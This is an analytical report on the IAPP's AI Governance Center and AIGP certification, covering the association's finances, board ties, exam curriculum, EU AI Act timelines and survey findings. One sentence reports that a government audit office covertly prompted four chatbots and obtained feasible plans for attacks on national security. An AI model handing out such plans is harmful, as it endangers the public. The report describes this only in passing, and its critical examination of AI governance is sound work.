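# The IAPP AI Governance Center and the AIGP Certification

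## How a privacy association came to AI governance: its records and statements

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a not-for-profit association in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. It trains and certifies people who manage personal data in companies and public bodies, and runs conferences and publishes news for them. In May 2023 it opened an AI Governance Center, and then created the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification for people who oversee AI. Much of the public evidence about the Center and the certification comes from the IAPP, which earns money from the training and the exam.

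AI governance means the policies, roles, assessments and controls an organisation uses to direct and check how it builds and uses AI. For example, a hospital that wants software to rank patients by urgency has to decide who may approve the purchase, who tests the software for errors and bias, what records to keep, and who can switch it off. Ashley Casovan, who runs the Center, described a similar range of work in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, including writing internal rules, setting up committees, evaluating systems for bias and arranging independent audits.

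The AIGP is a professional certification, a voluntary credential from a private body. It differs from a licence, such as the one a doctor needs to practise, which is a legal permission that a public authority can withdraw. An employer may prefer or demand an AIGP, but people work in AI governance without one.

### From 300 members to 80,000

The IAPP dates from 2000. J. Trevor Hughes, its president and chief executive, was a privacy lawyer at a technology company in Massachusetts when he took over the association, which had a volunteer board and no headquarters. "We had 300 members back then," he told Business NH Magazine about twenty years later, when the magazine put membership at 75,000 in 150 countries. In May 2023, InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* described Hughes as representing 80,000 professionals. His official biography, the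 IAPP's *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*, still gave the figure as "over 80,000" in 2025. The rounded figure has barely changed since the Center opened, and it doesn't show whether AI has brought in new members.

ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax filings, lists the association's revenue as $12.0 million in 2013 and $71.3 million in 2024. Revenue rose most steeply around the time the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in 2018. Income from the association's services grew from $14.5 million in 2016 to $41.3 million in 2018. The IAPP therefore knew from its own accounts how much a large new law can increase demand for training.

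### The launch of the Center

On 10 May 2023 the IAPP (2023) announced the Center and promised a weekly newsletter, an annual conference starting in Boston that November, and new training and certification in AI governance. In a letter to members, the IAPP said its board had approved the Center unanimously. Both texts cited a 2023 survey in which more than half of the respondents designing AI governance were building it on top of privacy programmes.

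The first advisory board had seventeen members. They included the chief privacy officers of Microsoft (Julie Brill), Google (Keith Enright) and IBM (Christina Montgomery), academics from Oxford, Brown and Ohio State, and officials from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's media and technology regulator. Most of the others were privacy lawyers and compliance officers. The association's 2023 tax filing lists five of the seventeen, including Brill, as directors, so some of the advice came from inside the association.

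Eight of the seventeen were still on the board in May 2026, according to the IAPP's *AI Governance Center Advisory Board*. The officers from Microsoft, IBM and eBay had left, along with the NIST official. Enright had moved from Google to Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The ten newcomers included lawyers from OpenAI, Cohere, Adobe and Oracle, the general counsel of the Mila research institute in Quebec, the AI auditor Rumman Chowdhury, and the chief executive of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Eight of the eighteen members listed the AIGP among their credentials.

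### Hughes's argument, and where privacy experience runs out

Hughes explained his reasoning most fully later in 2023, in the IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*. He argued that a law achieves little until people inside organisations apply it. Because legislators were writing AI rules, he expected organisations to soon need "hundreds of thousands" of staff to carry them out, but he gave no calculation for that estimate.

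Hughes then turns to the GDPR. Privacy was already a growing field when regulators began to require organisations to designate qualified people. Demand exceeded supply, and companies were still catching up long after the law took effect. He estimates that the world is still short of tens of thousands of privacy staff, and argues that training people before the AI laws arrive would avoid a repeat. He thinks the fastest people to recruit are those already working in privacy, cybersecurity, data governance, risk management, compliance and ethics, but he calls retraining them "only a partial solution". To build a profession, he also proposes a common body of knowledge, training, recognised credentials, a code of conduct and support from regulators.

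The argument for privacy staff in particular is that they already do relevant work. In a 2026 article that examines the idea in practical terms, privacy consultant Teresa Troester-Falk lists this work as risk assessment, analysis of how data is used, vendor oversight, documentation, human review and escalation. Hughes also told Tech Brew, in *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance*, that privacy leaders were already being given responsibility for AI in over half of cases.

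That last observation is weaker than it looks, because it shows where managers sent the work but not whether the recipients could do it. The argument that a shortage of staff creates a need for certificates is also weak. Hughes cites a US executive order that requires federal agencies to name responsible officials and train them, and drafts of the EU AI Act that call for human overseers with competence, training and authority. As he describes them, neither requires a credential.

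Hughes told Tech Brew that privacy staff needed to learn about algorithmic bias, fairness and tests for discriminatory outcomes, and he added content moderation and intellectual property. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* gives a more detailed example, the deletion request. A privacy officer knows how to find a person's records and have a vendor erase them. But if the vendor has trained a model on those records, erasure may require retraining the model or using specialised "unlearning" techniques, which many vendors have not put in place at scale.

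She would have data scientists own the methods and metrics of bias testing, and engineers build the controls on AI agents. Security teams would test for prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads), model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from). She warns that privacy teams often take on these tasks only because nobody else has claimed them. In the IAPP's *Why privacy teams are the missing link in AI governance*, a contributor recalls friends in the field whose minds go blank at terms such as "model drift" and "red teaming".

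Some AI risks involve no personal data. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that in spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office covertly prompted four leading chatbots and obtained feasible plans for attacks on national security and the economy. A privacy review starts with whose information a system processes, so it would probably miss such a danger.

Omer Tene, whom ProPublica lists as the association's chief knowledge officer as late as 2020, made the general form of this objection around 2023. TeachPrivacy's *Is AI Policy a Privacy Issue?* quotes his view that AI raises many policy issues, "most of which have little to do with privacy", and his warning about people whose only tool is a hammer. Kris Klein, who leads the association's work in Canada, replied in a column for the IAPP (2025) that the two fields had by then undoubtedly intertwined, along with cybersecurity. Klein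 is right about how jobs have changed, but that does not settle Tene's point, which was about the nature of the problems. The association still gives Tene a platform, and the IAPP's *Omer Tene* shows him speaking on the EU AI Act at its 2025 AI governance conference in North America.

On this evidence, privacy experience prepares people well for the procedural side of AI governance (assessments, records, vendor questions and escalation) but poorly for technical testing and for dealing with misuse of a model's abilities.

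### Casovan, the conferences and the research staff

The IAPP (2023) appointed Casovan as the Center's first managing director on 12 October 2023. She had worked on responsible AI rather than in a privacy office. As director of data and digital for the government of Canada, she had led development of what the association calls the first national government policy for responsible AI. She had then run the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit whose president, Seth Dobrin, sat on the Center's first advisory board. Her new job was to direct the Center's content and represent it publicly to companies, regulators and international bodies.

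Her case for the profession is broader than the one Hughes made at the launch. She argued in MLex's *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance* that people must oversee AI systems. She told AdExchanger that the job now requires staff to look beyond compliance and understand technical evaluations, and that practitioners might come from privacy, cybersecurity or data governance. She also volunteered that the association's surveys of privacy professionals introduce "a little bias" into its findings about who does the work.

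The association's conferences widened in the same way. AI Governance Global began as a separate event in Boston in November 2023 and had editions in Europe, Asia and North America by 2025. In 2026 the association kept a European edition, planned for Dublin in June, but combined the American one with its older Privacy. Security. Risk. conference, in Seattle in October. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan reports that discussion in Seattle had moved from principles to implementation, with much attention to suppliers who add AI features to software a company already uses. He works for Ireland's inward investment agency, which gives him an interest in the subject. Hughes, Dinzeo and colleagues (2026), reporters for the news service MLex, wrote that the association had rebranded its flagship spring meeting in Washington to reflect a growing focus on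 AI, and Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, judged that AI governance no longer felt like an addition to a privacy conference.

The IAPP Westin Research Center houses the association's research and its research fellows. A board of academics, policymakers and practitioners helps set the research agenda and, according to the IAPP's *Research Advisory Board*, also looks for funding.

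### Income, supporters and directors

US tax law treats the IAPP as a business league, a category for organizations that promote the common interests of a trade, and not as a charity. The IAPP relies on income from what it sells. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the last full year before the Center opened, divides its service income as follows.

| Source of income, 2022 | Amount | Share |
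|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million | 35% |
| Events | $18.7 million | 35% |
| Membership dues | $12.9 million | 24% |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million | 6% |

The return has no separate line for sponsors. The association paid the testing company Pearson $1.35 million to administer exams. It spent $3.4 million on advertising and promotion and about $0.5 million on research, not counting staff salaries.

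It is hard to establish how much AI has added to the association's income. MLex reported that about 200 people sat the first AIGP exam in Washington in spring 2024, and *AI governance professionals*, by Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, later noted the sale of the 10,000th AIGP training. Service income rose by $4.5 million in 2024, to $63.7 million, but it had risen by $5.7 million in 2023, before anyone had taken the exam, so the totals alone don't show whether the certificate contributed. The change in the association's stated mission is clearer. In the 2023 filing, copied in Intellispect's *International Association of Privacy Professionals*, the mission was to improve "the profession of privacy". A year later, in Lucido's *International Association of Privacy*, it covered "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility".

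Companies backed the Center early. The IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2 October 2023) named 45 "foundational supporters" and said they had committed to train more than 1,000 employees, a little over twenty each on average. The list included Google, Microsoft, IBM, Pfizer, Workday and seven law firms. The release described the supporters as including "global government agencies", but none of the 45 is one. It also opened sales of the association's own AIGP course, so the pledge seems to be partly an agreement to buy that course in bulk.

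Several supporters had products to sell to the people in training. Credo AI and Enzai make AI governance software, and Transcend makes privacy software. OneTrust (2023), a larger vendor, joined a month later at the Boston conference and used the announcement to advertise its new tool for tracking AI risks. RadarFirst, another software company, advertises in the web versions of Hughes's essay and the launch letter. It also ran a session at the 2026 summit, and advised on the closing slide of *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident* (2026) that AI governance duties would "need tools to help". These ties are normal for a trade association, but they give the vendors and the IAPP a shared interest in a large and growing profession.

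The association's board has similar ties. In February 2026 the IAPP (2026) announced three new directors, including Jessica Lee, OpenAI's head of privacy legal. Workday's chief privacy officer became chair, Montgomery, by then at General Motors, became vice chair, and Microsoft's Brill stepped down. A second OpenAI lawyer was on the Center's advisory board, so a leading AI developer had employees on both boards. According to the 2024 filing, directors were not paid.

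### Policy neutrality and the critics

The IAPP describes itself as "policy neutral", meaning that it takes no position on what the law should be. Its editors attach a note saying so to opinion pieces, including those by its own staff. The claim has some support. The association reported no payments to lobbyists in 2023, and it publishes views that don't help its sales. Troester-Falk's article, for example, chides privacy staff for seeking "another credential" before they recognise what they already know.

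Much of what the IAPP publishes now covers AI policy. On 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the Washington office, reviewed proposals for governing recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. He covered a report by California's expert group, a bill in the House of Representatives, and the limits on development speed proposed by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* two days earlier, Casovan discussed open letters from OpenAI and Anthropic. She reported a concern, raised on a panel she shared with a Microsoft employee and an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher, that fear of catastrophe can overshadow the problems of AI already in use. She added that those who buy, use and govern AI play a crucial part in shaping it.

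Both columns deal with rules that would bind OpenAI, but neither gives reason to think that a director's employer influenced it, and Zweifel-Keegan discusses the ideas of OpenAI's main rival at length. The IAPP is not neutral about its own trade, however. Hughes's essay asks regulators to recognise and encourage a credentialed workforce, a policy from which the IAPP would profit.

Scholars have raised a deeper complaint about the privacy profession from which the Center grew. *Privacy Compliance* (Waldman, 2021) argues that many privacy professionals have come to treat company-friendly ideas of privacy as common sense. For *Unpacking Expertise in the Privacy Tech Industry* (2024), Grover spent 18 days observing industry conferences, interviewed 29 people and went through training and certification himself. Using the IAPP as his example, he found that the industry divides expertise into technical,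 legal and operational compartments and gives little say to people outside them, including those whom privacy law protects. A senior developer told him they could not vouch for their product's compliance because it relied on other companies' systems that they could not inspect. Grover studied privacy software, and some of his findings may not apply to AI, but a company that deploys an outside supplier's model is in much the same position as that developer.

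The most public dispute came in April 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the closing keynote at the association's Washington summit with his co-founder at Tools for Humanity, a company that scans irises to verify identity. Asked what privacy meant to him, Altman said he "would be too shy to say that in this room". Bloomberg Law's *AI Leaders Find Even Talking About Privacy Concerns a Struggle* (2025) reported that some attendees called the session a "sales pitch" and that the privacy chief of Tools for Humanity had helped to organise it. Hughes replied that any executive who appears on the stage is paying attention to privacy, and that people might not like what such speakers say, "but they're showing up". That is a fair reason to invite Altman, but it does not address the complaint that a speaker's own company helped to arrange the session.

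## What the AIGP exam tests: the curriculum documents

The IAPP's Body of Knowledge outlines everything the AIGP exam may cover. Version 2.1, which took effect on 2 February 2026, has four parts, called domains. Each domain contains competencies, and each competency contains performance indicators, the individual tasks or abilities on which exam questions are based. The document also includes an exam blueprint, which sets the minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain.

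| Domain | Questions | Midpoint | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | 18 | 21% |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | 21 | 25% |
| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |
| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | 23 | 27% |

The midpoints add up to 85, but candidates answer 100 questions. According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, the main web page for the exam, only 85 count towards the score. The other 15 are probably new questions being tried out.

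Law and standards make up about a quarter of the score. Privacy law is a small part of that, with four to six questions in the 2025 blueprint, so a privacy officer could not pass by knowing only privacy law.

### The four domains

Version 2.1 kept the domains of version 2.0.1, which the IAPP published as the *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). Domain I starts with definitions, types of risk, and the features that set AI apart from ordinary software, such as opacity, autonomy and probabilistic outputs. It then covers who in the organisation is responsible for what, how to train staff, and which policies should apply to a system from proposal to retirement. Candidates also need to know how the approach changes with a company's size, industry and tolerance for risk.

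Domain II covers older laws that apply to AI (privacy, intellectual property, non-discrimination, consumer protection and product liability), laws written for AI, and the main voluntary standards.

Domain III covers building AI. Its indicators include establishing a lawful right to use training data, recording where the data came from, and planning tests for accuracy, security and bias. Before release, the developer prepares documents such as a model card, which summarizes a model's purpose and performance. After release, staff watch for drift, a loss of accuracy as real-world data diverge from the training data.

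Domain IV covers choosing and deploying a system, whether it comes from a supplier or from the organisation's own engineers. The IAPP uses "developer" and "deployer" for sets of tasks, not for kinds of organisation, because many organisations do both.

### A hypothetical case: buying a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer with shops in the EU wants to buy software that scores job applications. The person in charge of AI governance first has to understand the use case (competency IV.A): what recruiters want from the software, what data the retailer has, and whether staff are ready to work with the software. The same competency covers the choice between running the software as supplied and fine-tuning it (training it further on the retailer's own hiring records). Fine-tuning would bring in tasks from Domain III, because the retailer would be doing some of a developer's work.

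Next, the retailer carries out an impact assessment (IV.B), a written review of whom the system could harm, how, and what the retailer will do about it. For example, software trained on past hires might mark down applicants with career breaks, many of whom are women. IV.B also includes identifying the laws that apply, which Domain II covers: privacy duties towards applicants (II.A), non-discrimination law in employment (II.B) and the EU AI Act (II.C).

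For the vendor contract, IV.B has an indicator on key terms and risks, and I.C has one on policies for suppliers. The Body of Knowledge doesn't list the terms, but for this purchase they would probably include who tests for bias, whether the vendor may train on applicants' data, and how much notice it must give before changing the model.

Once the software is running, IV.C calls for continuous monitoring and for periodic audits, security tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). The retailer could compare how often the software recommends men and women each month, and record complaints as incidents. Another indicator covers unintended uses, such as a manager using the scores for promotions.

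IV.C also includes a policy and controls for deactivating a system, or restricting where it runs, if the law or the system's performance requires it. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance who may switch the software off and how recruiters will handle applications without it.

About 30% of the exam questions belong to case studies, according to the AIGP handbook (IAPP, 2023, updated April 2024).

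### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires transparency about limited-risk systems such as chatbots, and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated. Candidates must know which systems belong in each class, the separate rules for general-purpose models, and the penalties. They must also know how duties differ between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. In the hiring case, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The 2025 blueprint gave the Act five to seven questions, and version 2.1 widened that competency to include other AI laws.

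The Act's timetable changed after version 2.1 took effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The high-risk duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due in August 2026 but are now due on 2 December 2027 (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

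HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026) notes that, despite the delay, most of the Act still applied from 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained full powers to demand information and impose fines. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. These bans came into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

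Anyone studying from material written before the summer of 2026 may therefore learn the wrong date for high-risk systems. The exam outline is less affected because it focuses on risk classes, duties and roles and contains no deadlines.

### Standards and study material

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map (establish the context and its risks), measure and manage. Candidates have to know these functions, their subdivisions and the companion Playbook of suggested actions.

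ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation controls its AI. BSI (2026), a certification company, describes it as the first international standard for such systems. Auditors use it to certify organisations rather than individuals. For instance, Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that an Atlanta accounting firm may now issue certificates to organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. An AIGP holder might help a company prepare for such an audit, but the exam requires only an understanding of the standard. Domain II also covers the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms.

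The IAPP left US state AI laws out of the 2025 version because they were "currently piecemeal and could easily overwhelm the rest of the exam content". It referred candidates to the AI Governance Center's tracker of state laws instead. The IAPP's *Certification FAQs* also recommend its free glossary, *Key Terms for AI Governance*.

The association's legal commentary covers far more than the exam outline. Zweifel-Keegan's *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* describes how California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois treat the most capable models as finished objects that can be reviewed at set points in their development. The outline names none of these laws, an omission that matters much more to someone who works for an AI developer than to a retailer buying software.

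### Revisions since 2023

The IAPP released the first Body of Knowledge in the week of 23 June 2023, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023). This was about six weeks after the Center opened. The IAPP said the document had six main parts and planned to review it every six months. Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, said the work went "much more quickly" than usual because so many people had volunteered. IBM, later a foundational supporter of the Center, commented on drafts.

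By April 2024 the curriculum had seven domains. The February 2025 revision cut them to four, and the IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates* list the removed material: the history of AI, laws and frameworks not yet adopted, a domain on unresolved issues, and "content deemed too technical and not tied to governance". The new indicators were mostly practical and included the differences between open-source and proprietary models, the extra liability of a company that deploys its own model, and the impact assessment of a system the organisation has selected, as in the hiring case.

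Version 2.1 made smaller changes. Besides widening the competency on AI laws, the IAPP added examples to some indicators and wrote "system" in many places where only "model" had appeared. "System" is more accurate for a buyer, since a hiring product also includes its data, its interface and the rules that turn a score into a rejection. The IAPP also removed ARIA, a NIST programme for evaluating AI. It added ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessments, and agentic architectures, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools.

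As of early December 2026, the IAPP does not seem to have announced a version for 2027. It reviews the document every year and promises at least 90 days' notice of new content. For changes to take effect at the start of February, as in the previous two years, it would have needed to publish them by early November.

### How the exam is written and scored

The exam went on sale on 2 April 2024, and the first candidates took it in person at the association's Washington summit that week. Sources differ on whether they took it on 4 or 5 April, but 4 April is more likely. The IAPP's own press release (2024) gives 4 April, while Jacob (2024), in *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*, reproduces a version that gives 5 April. Swift (2024), in *Critical insights from the IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2024*, places the exam on the last day of the conference, and a report in the same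 collection, dated 5 April, already describes it in the past tense. A month earlier, more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training.

A board of volunteers writes the questions. According to the IAPP, members serve for three years. They edit and approve questions, review statistics on how candidates answered them, and approve the passing score. The IAPP's *AIGP Exam Development Board* page lists 25 members from employers such as Mastercard, Google, Merck and Lockheed Martin. All but one hold the AIGP, and 15 also hold at least one IAPP privacy certificate. Most have legal, privacy or governance titles. One of the few exceptions is a lead statistical modeller and AI ethicist at Nationwide Insurance.

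All the questions are multiple choice. In 2024 each had one correct answer, but some now require several, and a partly correct selection earns no credit. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours, or about 100 seconds per question. With the optional 15-minute break, this comes to the three hours given in the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026).

The IAPP converts the number of correct answers to a score from 100 to 500, and the passing score is 300. In a fictional example in its general candidate handbook, the IAPP (2025) sets the pass at 50 correct answers out of 75, or two-thirds, so a score of 300 does not mean 60% correct. The IAPP tells candidates their scaled score and their percentage in each domain, but not how many questions they got right. Since no domain has its own minimum, strong answers elsewhere can make up for a poor result on law.

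The AIGP lacks the outside accreditation that the IAPP's best-known privacy certificates have. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body that checks certification programmes, accredits four of them under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for certifying people. As of June 2026, the IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page did not include the AIGP. The IAPP says it runs the AIGP under the same policies, which may well be true, but no accreditor has confirmed it. In its FAQs, the IAPP states more loosely that "IAPP's certifications" have ANAB recognition, which a reader could easily take to include the AIGP.

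### Training, prices and renewal

The IAPP built its first AIGP course in 17 weeks, although its courses usually take about a year. To save time, it invited experts to its headquarters to record video lessons. Marla Berry, the training director, told the IAPP's news service that the association would not print a book yet because the field was changing too quickly. The IAPP's official textbook, *AI Governance*, followed in 2026. The 388-page book has more than forty authors, and its topics include AI agents and cybersecurity.

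Different groups of experts develop the training and the exam, so the instructors do not see the questions. The IAPP's *Training Advisory Board* reviews the course, the practice exam and the textbook. The IAPP's *Certification exam* notice for a paper version of the exam at its autumn 2026 conference warns that the course alone does not guarantee a pass. Other companies teach the course as official training partners. The IAPP also warns candidates about unauthorised trainers who promise a pass. This advice is sensible, though it also protects the association's own sales.

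The exam costs $799 for non-members, the same as in 2024, when members paid $649. Online training costs $1,195 and the printed textbook $95. Someone who passes must either join the IAPP, for $295 a year, or pay a $250 maintenance fee that covers two years. Including that fee, a non-member spends $1,049 when studying only from free material, or $2,339 with the course and the textbook.

The certificate lasts two years. To renew it, holders keep up their payments and earn 20 continuing education credits. The 2026 study guide describes the 20 credits as an annual requirement, but the AIGP handbook, which sets out the rules in more detail, gives 20 per two-year term. An hour at a conference earns one credit, up to 12 per event, so two conferences can be enough. Reading earns one credit per 40 pages, up to five per term. Practical work, such as drafting AI policies or taking part in red-teaming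 exercises, earns at most seven. Holders do not retake the exam unless the IAPP revokes the certificate.

### What a pass can show

The exam has no entry requirements, though the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. The IAPP's handbook describes the exam as a test of "professional competence and experience", but a candidate with no experience can pass. Another IAPP credential, the Fellow of Information Privacy, requires three years of mostly privacy-related work.

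The IAPP is more exact about the level of the questions. It uses Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental skills from lowest to highest: recalling facts, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Most AIGP questions test the first four, but several performance indicators begin with "create" or "evaluate". The retailer's shutdown policy is one example. A multiple-choice question can show that a candidate recognises a sound policy, but not that they could write one and get managers to follow it.

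Some of the published sample questions are easy. In one, candidates choose the main purpose of an AI impact assessment from four answers: return on investment, potential benefits and harms, computing power, and design components. Most careful readers could choose correctly without having seen an assessment. The real exam may be harder, but it cannot test every point in depth. The 2025 version has 60 performance indicators, so there are fewer than one and a half scored questions for each on average.

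The outline covers little AI safety research. It lists misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, as one example of a risk. Domains III and IV both include red teaming as a periodic activity alongside audits and security tests. A holder should therefore know that a system needs red teaming and that someone must record and act on the results. The certificate is not evidence that the holder can do the testing or judge its quality. The 2025 cuts to technical content make those skills less likely, and they are also the skills in which privacy staff are weakest.

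The IAPP deliberately made the AIGP broad. It recommends the certification to lawyers, compliance staff, data scientists, project managers and social scientists, and it designed Domain I to apply to organisations of any size in any industry. Brenda Leong, the lawyer who edited the first training curriculum, said that not much applies to every kind of AI, but that there is "enough commonality" to treat it as one subject. The IAPP included only standards that are accepted worldwide or that newer standards build on. It leaves the details to certification holders. For example, it wrote that people whose organisations are subject to a US state law will educate themselves about it.

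## What the IAPP's surveys found about AI governance in organisations

The IAPP regularly surveys people in its field about how their employers govern AI. It uses the results to argue that organisations need more trained staff, and trade magazines and software vendors repeat its findings. Most of the AI reports have had a commercial partner, either a consultancy (FTI Consulting or EY) or the software vendor Credo AI.

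### The 2023 reports with FTI and EY

The IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), made with FTI, drew on interviews with people at organisations in six industries, including banking, retail and telecommunications, and on answers from 120 "privacy thought leaders" at an IAPP retreat in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. More than half of the organisations designing AI governance were building it on existing privacy programmes, a figure the IAPP quoted at the Center's launch. LaLonde and Kanthasamy add in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* that more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

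The retreat included some data scientists and engineers, but people who attend a privacy association's retreat are more likely than most to work where the privacy team leads on AI. Much of the work was also at an early stage. According to CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, only 30% had a formal process for deciding when an AI system needs an assessment, and 80% said their ethics guidelines had not yet turned into specific duties.

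The survey with EY reached more people. Between May and July 2023 the IAPP asked its members worldwide 43 questions and received more than 500 responses from over 50 countries. Sixty per cent said their organisation had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within 12 months. Because this figure combines existing functions with expected ones, it doesn't show how many organisations already had one. Fifty-six per cent thought their organisation did not understand the benefits and risks of using AI.

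In a December press release, the IAPP (2023) reported that 57% of privacy teams had taken on AI governance work and that 33% of respondents cited a lack of professional training and certification. LaLonde and Kanthasamy concluded that the time to professionalise AI governance "is now" and pointed readers to the Center's own training and certification. The AIGP exam went on sale four months later.

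### The 2024 survey with Credo AI

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is the association's most detailed study of AI governance in organisations. In spring 2024 the IAPP included 25 questions on AI governance in its annual governance survey, and more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered. It published the results with Credo AI in April 2025. Credo AI's policy director co-wrote the report, and seven companies contributed case studies.

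Seventy-seven percent of respondents said their organisation was currently working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among organisations that used AI for purposes such as data analysis or customer service, and 30% among those not yet using AI. The IAPP reads the 30% as a possible sign that some organisations put governance in place before they use AI. However, the group not yet using AI may be very small. The IAPP does not give its size, but the percentages in its tables are consistent with as few as 57 people, in which case only 17 said yes. Respondents whose employer forbids staff to use AI could also have said yes, since writing and enforcing a ban is a form of AI governance.

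"Working on" AI governance can range from drafting a policy to running a department. Only 39% of respondents said their organisation had a committee that dealt with AI, whether or not it also discussed other topics.

The most common obstacles were a poor understanding of AI technology and of the organisation's compliance duties, each chosen by 49% of respondents. Only 10% cited a lack of board support. Reporting to the board was harder, because 61% had no tangible measures of AI governance to report. Richard Sentinella, the IAPP fellow who worked on the study, told Treasury & Risk (2025) that organisations feel AI is helping them "but they can't necessarily measure it".

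On money, 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% sufficient, while the rest were unsure. Few people who run a programme think it has enough money, so the differences between groups tell us more than the total. With budgets of $1 million to $4.9 million, 27% were satisfied. Above $5 million, 62% were. (The report's text describes these two groups as showing the same pattern, but its own chart shows the opposite.)

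The results on staffing are less favourable to the IAPP's case than its summary suggests. The IAPP stresses that only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the next year. Yet only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. The first question may not have measured hiring, because elsewhere the IAPP describes the answers as the number of people organisations would need "to task" with AI governance, and an employer can give that task to existing staff. The recruitment figure is the better guide to demand for new staff in early 2024. The report found no sign that teams would grow much in 2025.

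The poor understanding that 49% reported is a reason to teach people about AI, but only 13% named an absence of professional training or certification as a challenge, which ranked it 19th out of 21. The IAPP sells both, and it deserves credit for publishing this awkward result. More respondents named a shortage of qualified AI professionals (31% in the report's chart, but 23.5% in its text).

### Who leads, and whether it matters

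Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, the same share as legal and compliance teams, while IT teams had it in 17%. Hughes said that privacy leaders were receiving responsibility for AI in over half of cases. Both figures can be true, because a team can take on some of the work without leading it.

The report recommends that privacy or ethics and compliance teams lead AI governance, based on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 67% where privacy teams led, 74% where ethics and compliance teams led, and 36% where IT teams led.

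This is weak support for the recommendation. The Act had not yet entered into force, so respondents were predicting their employers' compliance. Many may also have been judging their own department. The organisations also differed in size and AI use. Those where ethics and compliance took the lead had 43,460 employees on average, against 24,565 for the whole sample, and larger organisations tend to have larger AI governance budgets. Those where IT took the lead were less likely to use AI at all.

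### How Mastercard reviews an AI project

Mastercard's AI governance programme grew out of its work on the GDPR, when its privacy and data strategy teams began to cooperate. In 2022, after almost five years, the company brought the teams together in a central programme. The core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists.

Every department puts its AI projects through the team's risk assessment. The team screens each project, then concentrates on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It brings in other specialists according to the risks it finds. If a project might infringe someone's intellectual property, for example, an intellectual property lawyer joins the review.

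Any project that looks high-risk goes to the AI and Data Council, a group of senior leaders. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair it. The council and the core team then advise the department on the concrete steps it needs to take to reduce the risk.

The Mastercard case supports the view that privacy work is a good starting point for AI governance, and it shows the company adding the technical skills that privacy staff often lack. But the account is Mastercard's own and doesn't include how many projects the team has assessed, changed or stopped. Mastercard also had long experience of regulation, which a smaller company might not have. Two of the other case-study companies, IBM and Cohere, have ties to the Center.

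### From AI governance to digital governance

In September 2024 the IAPP (2024) published its first report on "digital governance", which covers privacy, AI, cybersecurity and online safety together. The second, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), came out in November 2025 and is based on a 74-question survey of IAPP members conducted between April and June that year. More than 600 people in 45 countries and territories responded.

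The IAPP's infographic on governance for growth (2025) sorts organisations by how well their teams coordinate. It places 35% in the least mature group, where privacy, AI and security staff work separately, 48% in the middle and 17% in the most coordinated group. It also reports that 74% of digital governance staff have a role in innovation or business growth. In the IAPP's infographic on deregulation (2025), 87% of organisations said they would keep investing in governance even if governments loosened the rules, though the question was hypothetical and the respondents' jobs depend on that investment.

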